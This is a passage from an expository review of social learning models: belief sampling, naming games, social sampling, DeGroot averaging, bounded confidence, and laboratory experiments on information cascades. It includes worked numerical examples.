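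In an earlier model of the same problem, published by Jadbabaie and others in 2012, agents take a weighted average of their own updated belief and their neighbours' full beliefs, and they learn the truth under the same two conditions. *Social Learning with Sparse Belief Samples*, by Salhab, Ajorlou and colleagues, replaces each neighbour's belief with a single sample from it. With this change, if all the agents trust their neighbours more than their own sources, there is a positive probability that they never learn the truth.

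Suppose everyone names the wrong restaurant several weeks in a row, and each person gives their own updated belief a weight of 0.4. In a typical week, a new tip multiplies the odds of the truth by about 1.4, but the averaging then multiplies the belief in it by 0.4. This belief falls by nearly half each week, so there is some chance that nobody ever names the right restaurant again. Each person would have learned the truth on their own. According to Salhab and colleagues, learning can still succeed if the society includes confident experts who can tell different alternatives from the truth.

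The newer rule needs an endless supply of signals to succeed. If Ann and Bob each had just one tip for the Italian restaurant and followed the rule, they would settle on a probability of 0.7. The rule's powers add up to 1, so it averages their evidence instead of adding it as Bayes' rule would. Deshpande and colleagues' agents would reach 0.845 from the same two tips, but only by reasoning correctly about each other.

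### Naming games

Agents can also use samples to agree on a word. In *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022) study two agents who look at the same objects from different angles and must develop shared names for them. They assume *joint attention*, meaning that both agents know they are looking at the same thing. In most models of this kind, the speaker instead learns whether the listener picked the right object, but Taniguchi and colleagues object that children rarely learn words from such feedback.

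For each object, the speaker draws a name from its posterior, given what it sees. The listener compares this name $w'$ with the name $w$ it currently uses, and adopts the new one with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\text{what the listener sees}\mid w')}{P(\text{what the listener sees}\mid w)}\right)$$

After going through all the objects, the listener revises its idea of what each name covers, and the two change roles.

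This is an instance of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is hard to calculate directly. The algorithm proposes a new value at random, then accepts or rejects it so that, in the long run, each value appears in proportion to its probability. Here the target distribution is the probability of each name given what both agents see. The acceptance rule would normally involve both agents' evidence, but because the speaker draws the name from its own posterior, the speaker's terms cancel and the listener can calculate the remaining ratio alone.

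Suppose Ann and Bob are looking at a fruit that is equally likely, before they see any evidence, to be a "lemon" or a "lime". Ann's evidence is four times as likely if the fruit is a lemon, and Bob's is twice as likely if it is a lime, so their pooled evidence gives odds of 2 to 1 for "lemon". Ann says "lemon" with probability 0.8 and "lime" with probability 0.2. If Bob currently says "lime", he accepts "lemon" half the time, so he switches with probability 0.4. If he currently says "lemon", he always accepts "lime", so he switches with probability 0.2. Switches in the two directions balance when he says "lemon" two thirds of the time, which is the pooled posterior.

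Neither agent ever knows that the probability is two thirds. In Deshpande and colleagues' model, each agent ends up holding the pooled posterior, but here that posterior exists only in how often the pair use each name. It is also a posterior in the researchers' joint model of the two agents, so it need not match any outside fact about which name is right.

Taniguchi and colleagues tested the method on photographs of fruit and images of handwritten digits, using neural networks to form the categories. The agents shared names and sorted the images about as well as a single system with access to both sets of observations. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extends the game to any number of agents, but its version only approximates the joint posterior.

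Human conversation might work this way if listeners accept names with roughly the right probabilities. *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023) examines whether human players do. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) still treats whether real communication carries out this kind of inference as an open question. Even if people in a naming game accepted names at the right rates, that would be far from showing that a whole language works this way.

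### Popularity as a prior

A large crowd can also represent a posterior as the share of its members who choose each option. In *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference*, Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2016) propose a rule called *social sampling*. You first pick an option to consider, with probability proportional to its current popularity. Then you look at one recent sign of its quality and accept the option with probability $\eta$ if the sign is good or $1-\eta$ if it is bad, where $\eta$ is above one half. If you reject it, you start again.

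Suppose exactly one trader makes money on 60% of days and the others on 50%. With $\eta=0.6$, here is what happens after a day when the most popular of three traders loses money and the other two make money.

| Trader | Share of followers before | Result | Share × chance of acceptance | Share of followers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | loss | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 40% |
| Y | 30% | profit | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 36% |
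| Z | 20% | profit | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 24% |

This is also Bayes' rule, with the old shares as the prior and the new ones as the posterior probability that each trader is the best. If everyone makes a new choice each day and the population is infinite, popularity reflects all the evidence so far, although each person looks at only a few of the latest results. Some people also keep trying the less popular traders, so the crowd keeps learning about them. In *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning* (Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021), this makes the crowd's choices match those of Thompson sampling, an effective way for a single agent to choose repeatedly among uncertain options.

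These people use popularity as the prior and count each day's results once, so they avoid Ann and Bob's mistake with the coin, which was to add other people's opinions to a belief that already included them. This works only if they give popularity the right weight. If people considered options in proportion to the square of their popularity, a 60–40 split would become 69–31 without any new evidence. In Krafft and colleagues' simulations, even small departures from proportional weighting made groups do much worse, while the exact value of $\eta$ hardly mattered.

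They tested the rule on a year of records from 57,455 users of eToro, a website where people can automatically copy each other's trades. Because the rule multiplies popularity by performance, it predicts that successful traders gain more new followers the more popular they already are. The records showed this pattern, and none of five alternative models reproduced it. The best-fitting value of $\eta$ was 0.51. Very few traders made money on more than 51% of days, so this value was close to the share of profitable days that could be expected of the best trader.

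This is fair evidence that people combine popularity with performance, but weaker evidence that they treat popularity as a prior. Users could sort the site's main table of traders by popularity, so they may have seen the popular ones first. In a second year of data, a model based on social information alone came closer to matching the rule's predictions. The theory also assumes that all users choose afresh each day, but some did not.

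In *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022) had more control over what people saw. They asked 600 people to classify imaginary gemstones, dividing them into three groups, each with ten generations of twenty. Everyone saw four new test results. From the second generation on, they also saw the answers of a random person from the generation before and could ask to see another's. Unlike the learners in a language chain, they were all trying to discover the same fixed facts, and each generation received new evidence.

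Evidence accumulated across generations, since the total from all of them helped to predict how many people chose a classification, even after controlling for the latest test results. But the coefficient for the latest results was nearly four times as large, whereas an ideal group would give them no more weight than earlier ones. People asked to see another person's answers on only 19% of trials, which suggests that many relied mainly on their own tests.

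A second experiment, in which 1,000 people designed spaceships from good and bad parts, gave a similar result. The correlation between a part's popularity and the total evidence for it ranged from 0.16, in small groups with little evidence, to 0.65, in a large group with plenty of strong evidence. The social sampling model predicted people's choices better than the simple copying model in four of the five conditions. In the fifth, which had the strongest evidence, the copying model's error was less than a third of the social sampling model's.

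## Agents who average the opinions they hear

A Bayesian agent in a network has to work out what its neighbours' neighbours had heard, which can be intractable within a few rounds of conversation. It also has to remember every past conversation. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) point out in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* that most people just react to what those around them think now. An agent that averages opinions needs to know only what its neighbours currently think, and a large group of such agents can still find the truth. If this simple rule does nearly as well as Bayes' rule, people have little reason to use a harder one.

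### DeGroot's model

In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each agent holds an opinion, such as a probability or an estimate of some quantity. Agent $i$ gives agent $j$'s opinion the weight $T_{ij}$, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Together the weights form the *trust matrix* $T$. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with the weighted average of the previous round's opinions:

$$p(t)=T\,p(t-1)$$

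Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give a three-person example. Suppose Ann listens equally to Bob and Carly, Bob listens only to Ann, and Carly listens only to Bob:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Here is what happens if they start with beliefs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 that the Italian restaurant is better.

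| Round | Ann | Bob | Carly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 0.619 | 0.594 | 0.575 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The limit is a weighted average of the starting opinions. The weights, $s$, measure each person's *influence*. Starting from the round-1 opinions, $T\,p(0)$, leads to the same limit, so $s\,p(0)=s\,T\,p(0)$ for any starting opinions, and therefore $s=sT$. This means your influence is the sum of your listeners' influences, each multiplied by the trust that listener places in you. Ann's influence equals Bob's, Carly's is half of Ann's, and Bob's is half of Ann's plus all of Carly's. Since the weights sum to 1, they are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and the limit is $0.36+0.20+0.04=0.60$. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) identifies this measure with eigenvector centrality,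 by which you are influential if influential people listen to you.

A strongly connected group reaches a consensus unless its opinions cycle. If Carly listened to Ann instead of Bob, Ann would alternate between 0.35 and 0.9 forever, and the other two would alternate in the opposite order. This can't happen if at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion.

The model assumes that people exchange numbers, which may not be the best way to share evidence. In experiments reported in *Distributed statistical inference in social interaction networks* (Zubak, Dronavalli and colleagues, 2024), groups that exchanged written messages made smaller errors than groups that exchanged only numbers.

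### Why only the first round is Bayesian

Suppose the friends want to estimate the average wait for a table at the Italian restaurant. Each starts with an estimate that has an independent, normally distributed error, and they have no other information. The precision $\pi_j$ of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. A Bayesian who hears these estimates takes their average, weighted by precision:

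$$\frac{\sum_j \pi_j x_j}{\sum_j \pi_j}$$

Suppose agents start with flat priors and each gets an independent, normally distributed signal about some quantity. If they average their estimates by DeGroot's rule, with trust proportional to each signal's precision, the first round is exactly Bayesian. The result doesn't carry over to averaging probabilities, because independent pieces of evidence should add up, and an average can't be more extreme than every opinion that goes into it.

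Averaging goes wrong in later rounds, when people count the same estimates again. Suppose that Ann and Carly each talk to Bob but not to each other, and that all three start with equally precise estimates. Each person gives equal weight to their own opinion and to each opinion they hear. After one round, Bob has the average of all three estimates, which is the best estimate anyone could form from them. A Bayesian Bob would stop there, and Ann and Carly would copy him. If Bob averages again, his own first estimate comes back to him through the other two, and its weight in his opinion rises from 1/3 to 4/9. In the long run, everyone's opinion gives Bob's first estimate a weight of 3/7 and the other two 2/7 each.

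DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term *persuasion bias* for this failure to allow for repetition. The bias makes a person's influence depend on their connections as well as their accuracy. In this example, it makes the variance of the final error only 4% higher than with equal weights.

DeMarzo and colleagues also show that persuasion bias can line up people's opinions on many issues along one left–right spectrum. In the three-person example, each round halves the gap between Ann and Carly and shrinks the gap between Bob and their midpoint to a sixth of its size. Bob therefore soon ends up between Ann and Carly on every issue.

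### When a large crowd finds the truth

Golub and Jackson ask when the consensus becomes accurate as a group grows. They assume that first opinions are independent and right on average. If each has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the largest influence in the group is $s_{\max}$, the variance of the consensus is $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2$, and

$$s_{\max}^2\,\sigma^2\ \le\ \sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2\ \le\ s_{\max}\,\sigma^2$$

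The error therefore shrinks to zero if and only if the largest influence does. Golub and Jackson prove that this is also true when some people's first opinions are more accurate than others'.

When listening goes both ways and people divide their attention equally, each person's influence on the final consensus is proportional to the number of people they listen to. Suppose that in a town of 1,000, everyone repeatedly averages their own opinion with a restaurant critic's, and the critic averages everyone's. The critic's influence is then one third, and it would be about the same in a town of a million. If the critic's first estimate of the wait for a table was ten minutes too long and everyone else's errors cancelled out, the town would settle on an estimate more than three minutes too long. This would happen even though the critic's estimate after the first round, the average of all 1,000,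 was almost exactly right. If instead nobody listened to more than ten people, including themselves, no one's influence could exceed 1%.

A small group can also have too much influence. If everyone else gives five royals a combined weight of 10%, the royals' combined influence $R$ is at least $0.1(1-R)$, so it is at least 1/11 however large the town is. In the Bayesian model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people do harm only if they are the sole source of information for infinitely many others. People who average are more easily misled, because a small group needs only a little of everyone's attention to do harm. The speed of agreement doesn't show whether a group has this problem, since a town where everyone copies one person agrees immediately.

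*Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) examines networks in which some people start without an opinion. The weight of an informed person's evidence then depends on how much of the network is closer to that person than to anyone else with evidence. A network that would pool evidence well if everyone had some may therefore lose much of it when only a few people do.

### Choosing a better rule

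In DeGroot's model, agents' first opinions eventually matter only as part of the average. In a variant by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, people give some weight $m$ to their first opinion in every round. Banerjee and Compte (2022), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, let each person choose $m$ to make their final opinion as accurate as possible. If people hear each other perfectly, everyone chooses $m=0$, which is DeGroot's rule. They also choose update speeds that use the group's information efficiently.

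If there is any error in what they hear, everyone chooses a positive $m$. Suppose Ann and Bob always hear each other's opinion as $\varepsilon$ higher than it is. If $\bar x$ is the average of their first opinions, their long-run average $y$ satisfies

$$y=m\bar x+(1-m)(y+\varepsilon)\quad\Rightarrow\quad y=\bar x+\frac{1-m}{m}\,\varepsilon$$

With $m=0.1$, the echo multiplies the error by nine, and with $m=0$ their opinions rise without limit. Banerjee and Compte show that, when errors are small, the chosen weight is roughly proportional to the cube root of their variance, so a variance of one thousandth can give a weight of around a tenth. These weights cause more disagreement than the errors alone would, but they are still lower than would be best for the group, partly because nobody considers how their own errors will echo through other people. In a network of two dense camps joined by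 a single link, a low $m$ makes opinions nearly unanimous within each camp but far apart between the two.

Another approach starts from Bayes' rule and weakens one assumption. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning*, study agents with *imperfect recall*, who treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a summary of everything those neighbours have observed. If this is their only departure from Bayesian reasoning, agents take weighted sums of log-odds, so averaging probabilities requires a further departure.

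These differences matter less for the final outcome if everyone gets a new private signal in every round. Oukaci and colleagues let agents use different averaging rules and change them over time, as long as the rules meet certain conditions. Everyone still becomes certain of the truth if the network is strongly connected and the group's signals can together identify the state.

The choice of rule still affects how fast agents learn. If one person gives a false state a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.26. After rescaling, a geometric average (the log-linear rule) gives 0.09 and a harmonic average gives 0.03. The harmonic rule spreads doubt fastest, and Oukaci and colleagues find that it has the best guaranteed learning speed in the family of rules they study. But one uninformed member can slow everyone's learning to less than an exponential rate, and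 no rule can exceed a limit set by how informative the members' signals are.

### Choices that make people certain

Averaging pulls opinions together, so other models are needed to explain lasting disagreement. One is the model of continuous opinions and discrete actions by Martins (2007), in *Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems*. As in the herding models, agents have a belief about which of two options is better but see only each other's choices. They treat every choice they see as a new piece of evidence that is right with probability $\alpha$. In log-odds, each observation moves an agent's belief by a fixed step:

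$$\nu=\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=0.7$, seeing a neighbour go to the Italian restaurant has the same effect as getting a new tip in its favour.

Martins placed 2,500 agents on a square grid, each starting with beliefs so close to 50–50 that seeing one opposing choice would change its mind. At each step, one agent observed a random neighbour. Stable blocks formed in which everyone chose the same option, and beliefs inside them became extreme. After an average of 800 updates per agent, many agents were about 800 opposing observations away from switching. These agents gave the other option a probability of about $10^{-295}$ at $\alpha=0.7$, and slightly less than 4% even at $\alpha=0.501$.

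The borders between blocks last longest where they are straight. An agent on a straight border has three neighbours in its own block and one in the other, so its belief strengthens by an average of $\nu/2$ per observation. After 100 observations it is typically 50 steps further from switching, give or take nine. An agent at a corner has two neighbours in each block, so its belief does not strengthen on average.

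These agents multiply odds correctly but ignore where the choices come from, as a naive observer of a herd does. Martins suggests that the rule probably approximates what rational agents would believe. That is hard to accept, because the agents get no new evidence after the start, yet become nearly certain by watching the same four neighbours repeat their choices.

The result also requires that agents see only each other's choices. *Continuous opinions and discrete actions in social networks* (Chowdhury, 2016) finds that, in a related model, agents in a connected network always reach a consensus if they can see each other's opinions.

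### Ignoring distant opinions

People may also stay divided because they don't listen to those they strongly disagree with. In *bounded-confidence* models, agents influence each other only if their opinions differ by no more than a threshold $\epsilon$. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes the two standard versions. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, all agents update at the same time, each taking the average of the opinions within $\epsilon$ of its own. In Deffuant and Weisbuch's, agents meet in random pairs and move their opinions closer together if they are already within $\epsilon$ of each other.

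Suppose five people start with opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and follow Hegselmann and Krause's rule. With a threshold of 0.2, the first three move to 0.2 and the other two to 0.65, and the two groups never influence each other. With a threshold of 0.3, the people at 0.3 and 0.6 can hear each other, which draws the groups together until all five agree on about 0.37 after four rounds.

Martins (2008), in *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models*, derives a similar rule from doubts about the speaker. Suppose Bob's belief about a quantity between 0 and 1 is a normal distribution with mean $x_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. He thinks that with probability $p$ Ann is as well informed as he is, and that otherwise her estimate $x_A$ could be any number in the range. The further her estimate is from his, the more likely he thinks it is that she knows nothing. His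 new probability that she is informed is

$$p^*=\frac{p\,\phi}{p\,\phi+(1-p)},\qquad \phi=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\,e^{-(x_A-x_B)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

and he moves a fraction $p^*/2$ of the way towards her. With $p=0.7$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the rule gives the following results.

| Gap between their estimates | Chance that Ann is informed | How far Bob moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.042 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.056 |
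| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.0006 |

An exact calculation would use $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$ in $\phi$, because both estimates are uncertain. Ann's influence would then fade in the same way, but over a wider range. If you round $p^*$ to 0 or 1, you get a bounded-confidence rule in which two people either move to the midpoint of their estimates or ignore each other.

In Martins's simulations with 10,000 agents, seven opinions survived when $\sigma$ was 0.02, but the agents reached a consensus when it was 0.1. If agents also updated $\sigma$, they became steadily more certain, and in one run the average $\sigma$ fell from 0.1 to about 0.000016. Most agents ended up with similar opinions, but they were no longer influenced even by agents who nearly agreed with them.

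Agents who follow this rule make a sensible Bayesian inference about whether a speaker is informed, but they don't remember earlier conversations. After each exchange, Bob keeps only a mean and perhaps a standard deviation, so he forgets his doubts about Ann and treats her next estimate as independent evidence even if she got it from him. Martins accepts that these are not Bayesian agents and says he used Bayes' rule only to find reasonable rules for them. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) reports an online experiment in which Martins's model was accurate only in specific circumstances.

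Agents can distrust surprising claims without using such a shortcut. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that fully Bayesian agents who are unsure of a source's quality display a form of confirmation bias. But according to *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026), Bayesians with different opinions converge on average if similar evidence keeps arriving, though they can disagree for a long time. Under a strict confidence threshold, by contrast, two separate clusters of opinion never merge.

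### Learning whom to distrust

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive a model in which agents learn about each other's reliability as they talk. The agents discuss several yes-or-no questions and may agree on some but not others.

A simplified case shows how this can make people's opinions diverge. Ann believes with probability 0.8 that the Italian restaurant is better. She thinks Bob is either always right or always wrong about restaurants, and gives a probability of 0.3 to his being always wrong. Bob says that the French restaurant is better. Before he spoke, the probability that he would say this and be right was $0.2\times0.7=0.14$, and the probability that he would say it and be wrong was $0.8\times0.3=0.24$. Ann's belief in the Italian therefore falls to 0.63, and her probability that Bob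 is always wrong rises to 0.63. If that probability had started at 0.7, his remark would have raised her belief in the Italian to 0.90. Agents in bounded-confidence models ignore people they disagree with, but agents in this model can move further from those people's opinions.

An exact Bayesian learns nothing when Bob repeats himself, because Bob would say the same thing whether he was always right or always wrong. But Caticha and colleagues' agents store their opinions and their distrust separately, so they forget how the two are connected. If Ann did this, hearing Bob say "French" a second time would raise both probabilities to 0.75, and a third time would raise them to 0.90. She would end up surer of the Italian than she was at the start, and convinced that Bob is unreliable.

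In simulations of 100 agents, this process usually split the population into two camps whose members trusted each other and distrusted the other camp. Chance differences at the start determined who joined which camp. Caticha and colleagues then gave every agent one of two meaningless labels and made some agents perceive more agreement with agents who shared their label and less with those who didn't. When this bias was common enough, trust followed the labels. Whether opinions also followed the labels depended on how many agents were biased. On a scale from −1 to 1, the alignment between labels and opinions was about 0.60 in one case where every agent had a moderate bias, but only 0.03 in another where half of them had a bias twice as strong, because the unbiased half still formed camps that included both labels.

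## Do people maximise, match probabilities or make errors?

How people turn beliefs into choices can determine whether a group keeps learning. Suppose everyone in the restaurant town knows of two tips for the Italian restaurant, each right with probability 0.7. The next diner's belief in the Italian is 0.70 if her own tip favours the French restaurant and 0.93 if it favours the Italian. A maximiser goes to the Italian either way, so nobody learns anything from her choice. A sampler goes there 70% of the time with the contrary tip and 93% of the time with the supporting one. An onlooker who sees a sampler go to the Italian can therefore raise his belief in it from 0.845 to 0.859. If she goes to the French restaurant, he can lower it to 0.768.

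Samplers in a line can never get stuck in a cascade, but they learn slowly. Once they are nearly certain, each further visit to the Italian adds only about 0.8 to the odds in its favour. People who try to maximise but sometimes slip can also keep learning, provided they slip more often when their own tip favours the other restaurant.

### Short lines and long lines

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the herding model with balls and urns. Six players took turns to look privately at a ball drawn from one of two urns and then guess publicly which urn it was. They earned money for a right guess, and each ball indicated the right urn two thirds of the time. When the first guesses agreed, later players usually followed them, regardless of their own ball.

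Players did not always follow the cascade, though. According to a later analysis by Goeree and others, they went against it more than 25% of the time when their ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their ball supported it. Maximisers who read the earlier guesses correctly would never have gone against it. Samplers with the same beliefs would have done so 33% of the time in the first case and 11% in the second, so the players were less random than samplers but more random than maximisers.

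Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment, and 62% of their ten-person lines ended in a cascade that never broke. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, had students at two Californian universities play in lines of 20 or 40, earning $1.00 for a right guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. Each ball indicated the correct urn either five ninths or two thirds of the time. Goeree and colleagues counted a cascade as starting when one urn was ahead by two informative guesses.

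All 322 lines produced a cascade, but only 25 of these cascades lasted to the end. With the weaker signals, none of the 56 lines of 40 people kept its first cascade, and these lines averaged 7.5 cascades each, compared with the one that the standard theory predicts. The people who broke cascades held a contrary signal 84% of the time, so everyone behind them could learn something useful from a break.

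The title's "self-correcting" applies to the overall trend more than to individual cascades. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in only about 21% of cases and usually formed on the same wrong urn. But when a right cascade broke, a wrong one followed less than 6% of the time. Switches from one urn to the other were therefore more often corrections than mistakes, and later cascades were right more often than earlier ones.

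How easily cascades break also depends on how accurate the signals are. In one extra session, where each signal was right 75% of the time, 28 of 30 lines of twenty people kept their first cascade to the end.

### An equilibrium with errors

Goeree and colleagues explain these results with *quantal response equilibrium*, an idea that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players make softmax choices, and everyone allows for everyone else's errors. If a player believes in urn A with probability $\pi$, and a right guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, then

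$$P(\text{guess A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(2\pi-1)}}$$

Costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. Going against a cascade costs less, in expectation, if your own signal is contrary, so people with contrary signals do it more often. Every guess is then informative, and Goeree and colleagues prove that the public belief converges to the truth:

1. Suppose urn A is the right one, and let $\ell$ be the public odds against it. A guess $c$ multiplies $\ell$ by $P(c\mid B)/P(c\mid A)$.
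2. That guess occurs with probability $P(c\mid A)$, so the average multiplier is $\sum_c P(c\mid B)=1$. The odds against the truth are therefore a martingale, and since they can't be negative, they settle at some finite value.
3. They can't settle while the public is still uncertain, because every guess would move them again.
4. The public must therefore become certain, and it can't become certain of the wrong urn, because $\ell$ would then be infinite.

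The same proof works for samplers if everyone knows that they sample. Softmax players, unlike samplers, would still occasionally guess wrong after becoming certain, about 1.4% of the time at the best-fitting $\lambda$ from the model with a bias towards people's own signals.

That bias was large. Some players' own signal exactly cancelled the evidence from earlier guesses, making both urns equally likely. Samplers and softmax players with correct beliefs would then choose at random, but 85% of these players followed their own signal. Goeree and colleagues therefore modelled players as counting their own signal as $\alpha$ signals, and estimated $\alpha$ at about 2.5. The table below applies their estimates to the diner who knows of two tips for the Italian restaurant.

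| How the diner chooses | Goes to the Italian with a contrary tip | Goes to the Italian with a supporting tip |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling | 70% | 93% |
| Softmax, $\lambda=6.12$ | 92% | 99.5% |
| Softmax, $\lambda=4.23$, own tip counted 2.46 times | 31% | 98% |

Like overconfidence in the herding models, this bias can help the people who choose later. If 85% of diners followed their own tip when indifferent, instead of tossing a coin, the cascades in the restaurant example would be right 81% of the time rather than 75%.

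The good fit of this model is only limited evidence for softmax errors. Goeree and colleagues also tried a model in which some players guess at random and others reason one or more steps beyond them. The alternative and the simple softmax model, each with one free parameter, fitted almost equally well. Adding the bias towards people's own signals to the softmax model improved its fit by much more than the difference in fit between those two models.

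### A threshold of two to one

A single experiment has few observations of any particular situation, such as three guesses for urn A followed by a player with a signal for B. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) therefore combined data from 13 experiments and estimated, for each situation, how often a player would have won by contradicting their own signal. Players with correct expectations should contradict their signal whenever the odds that it is wrong exceed 1 to 1. The average player did so only when the odds exceeded about 2 to 1.

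In the herding example, the odds were 1.3 to 1 that Carly's tip was wrong, so she was right to ignore it. The average participant in her place would have followed it. When players could expect to earn more by following others, most did not do so. Weizsäcker (2008), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that players in these situations earned 53% of what they could have, barely more than if they had chosen at random.

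Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Weizsäcker estimated the payoffs from how often signals turned out to be right in the data. In a small sample, signals that are right two thirds of the time may happen to be right only half the time, which makes contradicting them look more profitable than it was. The participants knew the true rate, so they had no reason to act on these chance deviations. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also simulated players with correct expectations and softmax errors. By Weizsäcker's measure, these players too seemed overly reluctant to follow others.

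They then recalculated the payoffs with the true rates, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, mostly from the same experiments.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning by contradicting the signal at which half the players do so | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Share who contradict their signal when they should | 44% | 60% |

By the new measure, players earned 87% of the best possible amount when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own signal. The data still reject the hypothesis that players had correct expectations, but people learn from others much better than the first analysis suggested. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly disappeared.

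The correction seems right, since a test of people's expectations should use the probabilities they knew. Even the corrected threshold of 0.61 is hard to explain by randomness alone, because samplers and softmax players with correct beliefs would contradict their signal half the time when it had an even chance of being wrong. The higher threshold suggests that people also misjudge the evidence.

The two analyses disagree about when people learn best. In the web appendix, Weizsäcker shows that later players are fairly quick to follow earlier guesses when those guesses all agree, and takes this as a sign that people learn better from clear evidence. After correcting the payoffs, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues attribute it to players having more to gain from following unanimous guesses.

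### Ignoring a good signal

If people simply gave too much weight to their own signals, those with the best signals should be the least likely to join a herd. Two experiments found that these people join too readily. In *Fragility of Information Cascades* (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2008), nine people guessed in turn with signals that were right two thirds of the time, while better-informed players watched them. The better-informed players' signals were right 80% of the time, which makes each worth two of the others. In theory, a better-informed player with a contrary signal should break any cascade, but players did so in fewer than 35% of 107 opportunities.

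Koessler and colleagues also paid participants to state their beliefs accurately during the game. Participants became more confident in the herd's choice as the herd grew, although in the standard theory guesses add no information once a cascade has started. This need not be a mistake, because if some people with contrary signals dissent, as they did in Goeree and colleagues' experiment, a long run without dissent is good evidence that the herd is right.

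In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) tested this defence by measuring how much information the earlier guesses carried. Seven people with signals of medium quality guessed in public. Others watched them and guessed in private, with signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time. Even long runs of identical guesses carried no more information than two medium signals, so someone with an 86% signal should always have followed their own signal. But once the guesses against it outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average person with such a signal went along with the majority. These people would have earned more if they had not seen the others' guesses.

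People with the weakest signals herded too little. They followed a single contrary guess only slightly more often than their own signal, although following the guess paid 1.75 times as much. Counting one's own signal two and a half times, as in Goeree and colleagues' model, can explain this reluctance, but it can't explain why people with strong signals herded too much.

March and Ziegelmeyer looked for the causes in three further experiments. In one, people saw others' actual signals, so they had nothing to infer from anyone's behaviour. In another, they saw guesses by computer players they knew to be perfect Bayesians. In the last, they again saw guesses by people. People with strong signals followed the crowd too much in all three experiments, most of all when they watched the computers. This suggests that they combined the evidence badly and drew the wrong inferences from guesses. With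 weak or medium signals, people learned fairly well from the computers when the run of guesses was short, but less well from other people. They seem to have underestimated how much other people based their guesses on their own signals.

Individuals also varied. In the first experiment, people divided almost equally into good learners, conformists who herded too much, and dissenters who relied too much on their own signals. A rule fitted to average behaviour may therefore describe few of the people in a group.

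### Probability matching

Psychologists have found a different kind of departure from maximising in simpler tasks. In a typical experiment, people repeatedly choose between two levers, one of which pays off, say, 70% of the time and the other 30%. The best strategy is always to choose the first lever, but many people choose it only about 70% of the time.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done?* that people behave similarly in more complex tasks. They discuss a 2006 study in which Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best Bayesian prediction, and the answers were spread out much like the posterior, as if each person had drawn a single answer from it.

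A crowd can show this pattern without anyone sampling. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed that a simple rule of thumb could produce similar averages if each person knew only a few cases. Suppose 70% of people remember mostly slow-baking cakes and 30% remember mostly fast ones. If everyone gave the answer they thought best, about 70% would give a long baking time and 30% a short one, so the crowd's answers would match the probabilities.

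Evidence from individuals is therefore more useful. Vul and colleagues cite studies in which the same person guessed an unfamiliar quantity more than once and the errors were independent, as you would expect from separate draws. They also discuss an experiment in which more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test items. On average, people's answers matched those of a Bayesian who weighed every possible sorting rule. But each person's seven answers looked as if that person had picked one or a few rules and applied them throughout, a pattern that independent slips on each item would not produce.

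Deshpande and colleagues' networks pool evidence only because every message is a new draw, so it matters whether people draw again each time. If Ann makes one draw and keeps it, she will name the same restaurant every week, and Bob will learn nothing more from her after her first remark.

### When one sample is enough

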